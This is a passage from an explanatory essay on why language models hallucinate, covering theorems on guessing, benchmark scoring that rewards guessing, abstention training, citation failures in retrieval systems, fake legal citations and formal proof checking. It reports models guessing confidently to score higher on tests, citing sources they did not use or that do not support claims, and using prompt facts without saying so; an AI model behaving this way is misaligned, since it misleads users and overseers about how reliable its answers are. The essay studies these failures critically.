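This difference in questions probably also explains why semantic entropy did barely better than chance in their comparison, with an average AUC of about 0.53. The method was designed to catch arbitrary answers, but a model may respond consistently to a question it should decline. The entropy is 0 whether the model replies "I don't know" ten times or gives the same unsupported answer ten times.

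A separate program can act on a model's uncertainty for it. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets the model write an answer, computes an uncertainty score for it, and replaces the answer with "I don't know" if the score is above a threshold. The threshold is set using sample questions with known answers. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 sample questions right. If the threshold keeps the 600 least uncertain answers, and 450 of those are right, accuracy among the answers it gives rises from 50% to 75%, but the program also withholds 50 correct answers.

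Xu and colleagues derive a lower bound on this accuracy for new questions from the same source as the sample. Their own score, which measures how strongly the feed-forward parts shaped the answer, gave an average accuracy of 75.0% across six sets of questions. On average, one answer in four was still wrong, and the bound can't be used to identify which ones. The bound also doesn't apply to questions about officials' birthdays if the threshold was set on questions about capitals.

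The failure behind "March 12" depends on how the model came to say it. If Mara Lind's name is new to the model, the model may well have an internal signal that the name is unfamiliar, and the fault would then be in whatever fails to stop the answer. If her name is half familiar, the signal itself may be wrong. But if the model learned March 12 from a mistaken web page, it has no gap to detect. It could recognize her name, give the same date in every sample and report high confidence, just as it would for a true fact. Only evidence from outside the model, such as her birth certificate, would reveal the error.

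## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

A model can contain a usable signal that it lacks a fact and still guess. Kalai and colleagues gave the best-known explanation of this in a September 2025 preprint, revised and published in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that pretraining would produce falsehoods even if the training text contained no errors. Later training could remove many of these falsehoods, but the tests that developers compete on give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher.

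### Why writing is harder than judging

A person who writes only true sentences must be able to tell true sentences from false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for language models by using a model to classify sentences as true or false.

Within a finite set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish, let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of errors, with |*V*| and |*E*| for their sizes. The training text comes from a probability distribution *p* that gives errors zero probability. After pretraining, the model has its own distribution, *p̂*, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that *p̂* gives to *E*.

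The judge faces a test in which half the items come from *p* and the other half are errors picked at random, each with the same chance. It accepts a text if the model would generate that text with a probability above 1/|*E*|, and otherwise rejects it. Let *T* be the set of texts it accepts, and err<sub>iiv</sub> the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Theorem 1 holds for any model:

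$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$$

In the proof, each error that the judge wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. The model must generate that error with a probability above 1/|*E*|, because otherwise the judge would have rejected it. Each wrong acceptance therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err<sub>iiv</sub>.

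Now suppose the judge rejects some valid texts. Because *p* gives errors zero probability, the total probability it gives to all rejected texts is twice the share of the test made up of rejected valid texts. The model's total for the rejected texts is within δ of this. At most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's total is on valid texts, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest is on errors. Adding the bounds for both kinds of mistake gives the theorem.

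Suppose the plausible texts are birthday statements about 1,000 minor officials, 365 for each official, one per date, and the model has learned the format but none of the dates. It gives each of the 365,000 statements the same probability, 1/365,000. Since 364,000 are errors, the bar for acceptance is 1/364,000, and the judge rejects everything. The judge is right about the errors and wrong about every true statement, so err<sub>iiv</sub> is 1/2. *T* is empty, which makes δ zero, and |*V*|/|*E*| is 1/364. By the theorem, at least 363 in 364 of the model's statements are false. The actual figure, 364 in 365, is barely higher.

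The term δ measures a weak kind of calibration, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little probability as a group, scaling the whole group's probability up or down would reduce its training loss. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The theorem allows this because such a model has a large δ, since it produces that sentence far more often than it appears in the training text. So the theorem shows that a model can't both match its training text closely and avoid errors about things it has no means of judging, not that every language model must state falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues accept that a chatbot that doesn't hallucinate should therefore be poorly calibrated in this sense.

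A second theorem, which covers answers to prompts, replaces |*V*|/|*E*| with the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. For birthdays, this ratio is 2/364, because the true date and "I don't know" are both valid.

### Facts that appear only once

Getting a number from these theorems requires knowing how often the judge fails. Kalai and colleagues calculate this for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. They assume that each question has one right answer, which can be written in only one way and is drawn at random from a list, independently of every other question. They also assume that each training example gives either the right answer or an abstention. Birthdays in a fixed format fit these assumptions fairly well.

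Call a question a singleton if exactly one of the *N* training examples answers it, and let sr be the number of singletons divided by *N*. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where *E<sub>c</sub>* is the set of wrong answers to question *c*. This is the basis of their claim that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms matter for small collections. Even with δ at zero, they reduce the 20% to about 8% for a million training examples, and to 18% for 100 million. The percentage also refers to questions asked as often as they come up in the training text, so it counts famous people many times over.

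The errors fall on people the model never read about, since it could memorize facts it saw once. The number of facts seen once, called singletons, indicates how many such people there are. This method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a clerk reads 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them concern somebody who appears in no other notice. Turing's method estimates that the next notice has about a 20% chance of concerning somebody new.

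Mara Lind is one of these new people. Other people's birthdays provide no information about hers, so a model that guesses a date for her will be wrong 364 times in 365. It could answer "I don't know" for everyone like her, but it would then give that answer more often than it appears in the training text, and δ would grow.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that some training method comes very close to the bound, so the bound can't be made much stronger under their assumptions. They report that experiments by Miao and Kearns, published in 2026, largely confirm the relation between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

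The theory doesn't easily explain why models so often invent references to books and articles. Authors list their publications on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few references should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest a different cause for these errors: a neural network may be the wrong kind of model for the task. Their simplest example is the trigram model of the 1980s, which predicts each word from the two words before it. It makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time about whether "her mind" or "his mind" comes next. The explanation is plausible for references too, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one can attribute any error about a well-documented fact to a poor model.

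### Why a wrong answer costs nothing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain about Mara Lind, if developers reward it for doing so. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right expects to score

$$p - L(1-p)$$

Answering beats abstaining if this is above zero, which means *p* > *L*(1 − *p*), or *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*. The model should therefore answer only if *p* is above the threshold

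$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score for a random date for Mara Lind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | −0.99 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | −2.99 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −8.97 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any answer with some chance of being right scores better on average than no answer. In the question about Mara Lind, any penalty above 1/364 of a point would make guessing a random date worse on average than not answering.

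Real scores show the same effect. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of them right and 76.8% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini is more accurate, but with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would score about −56 points out of 100, against about −5 for GPT-5-mini.

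Kalai and colleagues checked ten evaluations that are popular leaderboards or are used in them. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives little. Under its instructions, graders give 3 or 4 out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so a model could score lower for admitting it doesn't know than for hallucinating. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but calibration error doesn't measure hallucination, because a model that gets every answer wrong has a calibration error of zero if it states 0% confidence each time.

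All this shows that scoring models on accuracy rewards guessing. It is less certain that this scoring is why models guess. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimize accuracy scores throughout development, which is very likely, but they don't have an experiment in which a different benchmark led to a different model. They also claim in their preprint that language models are always in "test-taking" mode, but GPT-5-mini is a counterexample, since it declined nearly two thirds of the questions without being instructed to.

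### Telling the model what an error costs

Some human exams have long penalised errors. Kalai and colleagues' new proposal is to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. They argue that a model can't be expected to weigh an error correctly without being told the stakes, since a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. In most of their tests, they expressed the penalty as a reward for abstaining, which creates the same incentives. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns *t* and a wrong answer earns 0. If *t* is 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

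When instructed to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of questions right and 76.7% wrong, slightly ahead of o4-mini, which got 20.2% right. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about six more right. Roughly nine in ten of the additional answers were wrong, so it had mostly been right to abstain.

The main experiment tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. It compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers under a consistency check, a simple way of reducing hallucinations. In the check, the model answers twice, then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it abstains. The table shows average scores, with the ordinary score before the arrow and the score with the consistency check after it.

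| Model | Accuracy, rubric not stated | Penalty of 1, rubric not stated | No penalty, rubric stated | Penalty of 1, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

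The check lowers every model's accuracy when the rubric isn't stated, so a developer who looks only at the first column would drop it. With a stated rubric, it helps every model at every penalty. Abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so for the "no penalty" column the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The improvement in that column shows that answering twice can help accuracy, but not that abstaining can.

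At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better to abstain from every question. The models were told to answer only if they were more than 75% or 90% likely to be right. They abstained more as this threshold rose, but the negative scores mean that the share of their answers that were right was still below it. Stating the penalty for an error isn't enough if a model overestimates its chance of being right.

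Kalai and colleagues concede that open rubrics are also somewhat artificial, because users rarely attach a confidence threshold to a question. A model could learn to follow the rubric in tests and keep guessing in ordinary conversations.

### Other explanations

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), by Ziwei Xu and two co-authors, argues that no language model can avoid hallucinating. The argument starts with any series of models that a computer can list, and a list of questions, one for each model. It defines the correct answer to question *n* as something other than what model *n* outputs, so every model in the series gets at least one question wrong. A longer version of the argument shows that each model is wrong infinitely often.

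The proof is sound but shows less than its title suggests. It counts any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". No finite system can answer every question, but a system can lack an answer without making one up, as a staff directory does when it doesn't list someone.

Kalai and colleagues cite more relevant proofs about breadth, by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and others (2025). They show that for many kinds of language, a model that generalizes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. For example, a model that hasn't read Mara Lind's birthday and never guesses can't state the correct date. The proofs explain why this trade-off exists, but not whether a particular model will tend to make errors or leave out valid answers. Changing GPT-5-mini's instructions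 raised its wrong answers from 21% to 77% without changing its weights. Its training must have determined how readily it answers by default, and the obvious place to look is what training rewards.

An older explanation is that models repeat the false things people write. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong, about topics such as superstitions and conspiracy theories. The best model of the time, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, while people answered 94% truthfully. Larger models tended to do worse, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better.

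Those results are now mainly of historical interest. Several studies cited by Kalai and colleagues report that post-training has reduced the repetition of common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, and Full Fact's 2026 tests of chatbots suggest the same. Imitation also doesn't explain DeepSeek-V3's changing answers about Adam Kalai's birthday, because a falsehood copied from the training text, such as a wrong date on a web page, should stay the same.

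A stronger alternative explanation is that people prefer confident answers. Kaitlyn Zhou and others reported in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that the human ratings used in post-training were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. A model rewarded on such ratings would learn to guess even if every benchmark penalized errors. This explanation also accounts for the confident tone of the guesses, which accuracy scoring doesn't. A grader who checks only the date gives the same mark to "March 12" and "possibly March 12, but I'm not sure", whereas a rater may well prefer the first.

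Benchmarks and raters probably both contribute to guessing. If benchmarks are the main cause, penalizing errors on leaderboards should reduce guessing in later models. If raters are the main cause, those penalties will do little until developers change what they ask raters to reward.

### A benchmark with a penalty

One widely used benchmark already penalizes errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built *AA-Omniscience* at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience* page). A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and models answer them without search. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and there is no penalty for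 declining to answer. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. By early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out the questions that the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. It is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are false. In April 2026, bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 therefore got 57 right and gave wrong answers to about 37, which is 86% of the remaining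 43.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added new ones and corrected others, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. As of 1 November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the best net score, 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, 68%. The published figures are enough to work out roughly what happened to every hundred questions:

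| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% |

(The last row adds up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable 5.1 gives about nine more right answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones, so it scores higher than Carbon when there is no penalty for wrong answers but lower when the penalty is 1.

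Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives Carbon a much lower figure and attributes it to an update of the benchmark on 7 November. This is probably a mistake. Six days earlier, Artificial Analysis listed Carbon at 11% and another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, at 4%, the lowest rate of any model. Voss also describes 4.2% as the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, which would fit Argon. The update could have changed Carbon's figure, but it would be a strange coincidence if it fell within a week from 11% to almost exactly Argon's. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) also calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Carbon led on the net score, not on the hallucination rate.

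A model that knows very little can still have a low rate if it declines to answer nearly every question it would get wrong. On the older version, the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, by MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights. Argon's rate of 4% is more impressive, but its net score was no higher than 46, so it got at most about 49% of the questions right.

The hallucination rate also counts toward Artificial Analysis's main ranking, where it can cancel the credit for a correct answer. Version 5 of the ranking gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. For a model with Carbon's results, a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than about a 58% chance of being right, so the ranking does discourage wild guesses. But suppose a model with Fable 5.1's results correctly answers one more question that it would otherwise have declined.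 Its 22 errors are divided by 31 instead of 32, so its hallucination rate rises from 69% to 71%, which cancels the gain in accuracy. A fixed penalty for each wrong answer would avoid this problem.

The benchmark's first year gives mixed evidence about the effect of penalties. Months after the benchmark's release, GPT-5.5 still had a rate of 86% along with the top accuracy, and it led the company's overall ranking. By the autumn, two Google models had rates of 11% or less. Those low rates fit the view that developers respond to a visible penalty, but Google may have had other reasons to train its models this way, and other developers saw the same leaderboard.

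### Rewarding doubt in training

Developers can also put the penalty into training. *TruthRL* (2025) describes a method with separate rewards for a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, whereas ordinary training on questions with known answers distinguishes only right from wrong. If the rewards are 1, 0 and −1, the model gets the highest average reward by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

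Mehul Damani and others proposed a different reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model gives an answer and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. The Brier score rewards honesty, so a model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right does best by stating exactly *p*, and it then expects to earn *p*<sup>2</sup>. That figure rises with *p*, so the model still gains by finding the answer most likely to be right. For Mara Lind, "March 12" with 100% confidence has an expected reward of −0.99. The same date with a confidence of 1/365 has an expected reward of almost exactly zero.

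Damani and colleagues found that this training made stated confidence much better calibrated without a noticeable loss of accuracy, whereas rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse. However, the model still doesn't learn to withhold an answer. It gives "March 12" with a low confidence score, and Kalai and colleagues point out that some users ignore such warnings. An application could hide every answer below a chosen confidence, so the same model could be used with different thresholds for a quiz and a pensions office.

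Training a model to abstain avoids that step but means it gives fewer right answers. This loss can be large, as with the consistency check, which reduced Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36% while raising its score with a penalty of 1 from 0.02 to 0.21. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, and a fixed reward in training sets the same tradeoff for every user.

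Later training can also undo a model's tendency to abstain. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and others, in which further training on new facts at first reduced hallucinations and then increased them. If a developer taught a model to decline questions about officials like Mara Lind and then trained it on a new staff directory, the developer would have to test again whether the model still declines to give birthdays that the directory leaves out.

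## Do cited sources and checked proofs supply the missing justification?

A model that declines to answer doesn't help someone who needs Mara Lind's birthday. Developers can instead let the model look up the date and name its source, so the reader can check an answer such as "March 12 (harbour authority staff directory)". People disagree about whether an answer needs this kind of support if the system that gave it is usually right.

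### Whether a reliable answer needs a reason

The case against requiring reasons is that people already trust thermometers, watches and their own memories on their record alone. On a reliabilist view, a good record is enough. If a model is well calibrated, a reader who accepts the claims it gives 95% confidence will be wrong about once in twenty times, with or without an explanation. An explanation might make the reader more likely to accept a false claim, since a model can write an equally persuasive one for a wrong date.

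The philosopher Laurence BonJour devised a well-known case against this view. In it, Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it, or that anyone could. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour thought it irrational for Norman to believe this, because from Norman's own perspective the belief is no better than a hunch.

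Someone who reads "March 12" on a screen has better grounds for her belief than Norman, because she probably knows something about the chatbot's record. But that record may not apply to her question. Suppose a chatbot answers 950 questions about well-known facts and gets 99% of them right, then answers 50 about the birthdays of minor officials and gets them all wrong. It is right 94% of the time overall, and a reader who applied that figure to Mara Lind's birthday would be far too confident in the answer.

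A reliabilist can reply that the chatbot should state a separate confidence for each answer. That would solve the problem if the figures were well calibrated for birthdays of minor officials, but someone has to establish this by looking up many of those birthdays. So even a reliabilist needs checkable sources for some answers, though not all. Corrections also require sources. In the case of the forged register, a system with no record of its reasons has no way to identify which beliefs to drop.

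A citation adds very little to a model's answer about the capital of France. It matters much more for one-off facts, where the model is least reliable but sounds no less confident.

### From a question to a citation

Developers call the usual method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model turns the user's question into a search query, such as "Mara Lind harbour inspector birthday". A search engine returns a list of documents with a short extract from each. A program opens some of them, cuts the text into blocks, and selects the blocks that best match the query, often by converting both into lists of numbers and comparing the lists. The program adds the selected blocks to the model's input, and the model generates an answer from that input. The citation is usually part of the generated text.

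Each of these steps can fail. The search may find a Maria Lind in another city. The program may select a table row without the heading that identifies the dates as dates of appointment. The model may receive the right page and still produce a date that its weights make probable instead of the one on the page, followed by a link to the page.

To judge the citation, a reader has to ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model relied on it. If the harbour authority has no staff directory, the model invented the source. If the directory lists only job titles, the source exists but doesn't support March 12. If the directory does give March 12, but the model would have produced that date whatever the directory contained, the model didn't rely on it. Checking whether a source exists takes about a minute. Checking whether it supports the claim requires reading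 it, and a reader can't tell from a single answer whether the model relied on it.

### How often citations fail

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, measured how often models cite sources that don't exist or don't support what they are cited for. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, published research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The questions on published research come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30. Another language model, playing the user, wrote a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation had three turns. Every turn included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

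In the three fields other than programming, a judging program takes five claims from each answer, looks for the cited source, and reads the full text where it can. A claim counts as an error if its reference is wrong or if the source doesn't support it. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

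The error rate therefore differs from the share of claims that are false, because a true claim with a wrong reference counts as an error and a claim that accurately repeats a source's mistake doesn't. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge marks a whole answer as an error if it contains any invented package or function. The average across the four fields mixes rates per claim with a rate per answer.

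On that average, Claude Opus 4.5 had errors in 60.0% of cases without web search and 30.2% with it, the lowest of any setup tested. GPT-5.2 Thinking, OpenAI's model at the time, went from 53.8% to 38.2%. But search raised the error rate for Opus on programming, from 25.7% to 29.0%, and for GPT-5.2 on legal cases, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for research questions. The last column below is calculated from the others and gives the share of claims with a sound reference that the source didn't support.

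| Model | All errors | Reference errors | Content errors | Unsupported, among claims with a sound reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 24% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 66% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 49% |

With search, both models nearly stopped citing papers that don't exist. But when GPT-5.2 cited a real paper, the paper failed to support the claim about half the time, which is not much better than without search. The existence of a paper it cited was therefore little evidence that the paper supported the claim.

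Fan and colleagues suggest that part of the cause is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results, so they cited documents they had not read in full. GPT-5.2 also cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources. Some of the gap between the two may therefore come from which sources they cited rather than how carefully they used them.

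The judge is a language model with search tools. On a sample of about 120 claims about research, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. Its errors could account for a difference of two or three points between models, but the fall from 83.9% to 29.5% is far too large for that. The models date from late 2025, and the average rate without search or extended reasoning had dropped from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, so newer models may well do better.

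In the fields that require citations, errors became more common as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later. The model receives the whole conversation as input each time, so an invented source from the first turn remains in the input and looks much like a retrieved one. Doyle's system ruled out such circular support, but nothing in a chat transcript marks which statements have support from outside the conversation.

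In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models tended to decline when asked about invented papers and artworks, but gave more false answers about real ones that few people have written about. Fan and colleagues think a few mentions in the training text are enough to make a model guess, which fits the idea that models are more likely to make errors about half-familiar names.

Specialist products have the same problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and others, which found that legal research tools built on retrieval hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases.

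### Whether the model used the source

HalluHard prompts models for word-for-word quotations, and Fan and colleagues treat a quotation that appears in the cited document as evidence that the model was drawing on that document. This is fair evidence of where the quoted words came from, but weaker evidence that the claim depends on them. A model could produce the date March 12 from its weights, then search for a page that contains the date and quote it accurately. Like Ingrid with her black cat, the model would have a good reason for its claim without basing the claim on it.

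Researchers could test this by changing only the date in the directory entry, from March 12 to May 3, and asking again. If the answer changes to May 3, the model was relying on the page. If the model still answers March 12 and cites the directory, it was not relying on the page it cited. The test works best on obscure facts, because a model can sensibly ignore a page that contradicts a well-known fact, such as one that gives Rome as the capital of France.

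A model can also rely on a source without reporting it. The models that Sutradhar and Roger trained on false facts often used a fact from the prompt without mentioning that it came from there.

Whether a model actually used the directory it cites matters little to a reader who opens the directory and finds the date, since she now has her own reason to believe it. It matters more to a reader who won't check and takes the citation as a sign that the answer came from a good process. It matters even more for an agent that has to withdraw its conclusions when the directory turns out to be wrong. If the agent recorded the directory as its source but used something else, it will drop the wrong beliefs.

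### What readers do with the answers

A citation supports the reader's belief only if the reader is inclined to use it. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarizes a study in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. Fluency apparently made up for the errors. One would expect this if the users, like most people who ask a chatbot something, had no independent way of knowing which answers were wrong.

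Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar similarly found that users trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when the information was "ridiculously wrong" (reported in McVerry 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Tools for verifying the answers helped make users more sceptical. This is mildly encouraging for people who want models to give checkable reasons, although more sceptical users aren't necessarily better at telling true answers from false ones.

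Lawyers have more reason than most people to check citations, because a court may penalize them for a false one. Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a software vendor. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a British list, had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by the end of October.

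Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that most of the listed cases involve fake citations, but some involve other AI-generated arguments, and deciding what to include takes some judgement. The total counts cases, not citations, and a single filing may contain a dozen invented citations. It also leaves out inventions that nobody noticed, and it can't be turned into an error rate without knowing how many filings used AI. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) gives 574 American cases for the first half of 2026, against 526 for the whole of 2025, though some of the increase may come from judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully.

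Legal Reader also describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Of these, 53% were cases that don't exist, 26% were real cases that the filing misdescribed, and 20% were quotations that don't appear in the judge's opinion. In HalluHard, by contrast, content errors greatly outnumbered reference errors. Part of the difference may be that people who write filings use chatbots without search, but nonexistent cases are probably also easier to detect, because a search is enough to find them and no one has to read the opinion. The court figures therefore probably understate how often a real source fails to support a claim.

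About 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves, who may not know that a chatbot can invent a precedent. But judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a restraining order from a federal court in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and attributed declarations to fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool. The district court called the errors "clerical", but in October 2026 the appeals court moved the case to another judge. An error in an order is worse than one in a brief, because later writers can cite the order as a source for the invented authority.

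Scientists have the same problem, and its scale is easier to judge. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* reports on a team that examined the references in half a million papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. The team found more than 1,100 references that were probably fake, about one for every 450 papers, and the rate was rising.

### Proofs that a program can check

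In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. The user writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks them.

In the earlier example about Mara Lind, suppose `h₁` is a proof of `Inspector lind`, and `h₂` is a proof of `∀ x, Inspector x → Official x`, which says that every inspector is an official. In Lean, the expression `h₂ lind h₁` is then a proof of `Official lind`. The kernel checks that `h₂` can be applied to `lind` and that `h₁` proves the condition `h₂` then requires, `Inspector lind`. If `h₁` instead proved that another woman is an inspector, Lean would reject the expression. It makes no difference whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or how convincing it sounds.

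A formally checked proof avoids most of the doubts that an ordinary citation raises. Readers can inspect the proof, and the kernel has verified that it supports the formal statement. How the model came up with the proof no longer matters, because the proof itself justifies the theorem.

What the kernel can't check is whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Lean accepts this theorem:

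`theorem odd_result (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = 17 := absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)`

In words, any natural number below zero is equal to 17. This is true only because there are no natural numbers below zero, so we learn nothing about 17 from it. Nobody would write this theorem by accident, but in one with a page of technical assumptions, two of them may contradict each other without anyone noticing, and every conclusion then follows. Definitions can also mislead. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning.

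A user can also leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning, or add a new axiom. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and gaps appear in that list, so these problems are easy to find, but finding a wrong statement takes someone who understands the subject.

In October 2026 OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a release of 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors. If a result has a complete Lean proof, a mathematician can concentrate on the definitions and the final statement, which are usually much shorter than the argument. Otherwise she has to check the argument line by line, and fluent writing may make a wrong step as hard to notice as a wrong date in a chatbot's answer.

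OpenAI claimed to have used the same model to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Radboud University describes the problem as solved. A formal version of the problem must specify the space the fluid occupies, its initial state, and what counts as a smooth solution. If any of these were specified slightly differently, a flawless proof could settle an easier question.

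Proof checking also complicates the dispute about reasons. A formal proof can have far more steps than anyone will read, so the mathematicians who accept it rely on the checker's kernel, much as people rely on a thermometer. A reliabilist can fairly say that even the best reasons ultimately depend on trusting a process. But a doubter can inspect any step of the proof, or run it through a second checker that someone else wrote. Asking a language model for Mara Lind's birthday a second time is not a comparable check, because the same weights produce both answers.

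Lean could not establish her birthday either. It could verify that March 12 follows if the directory entry is correct, but the entry's accuracy depends on the clerk who typed it.
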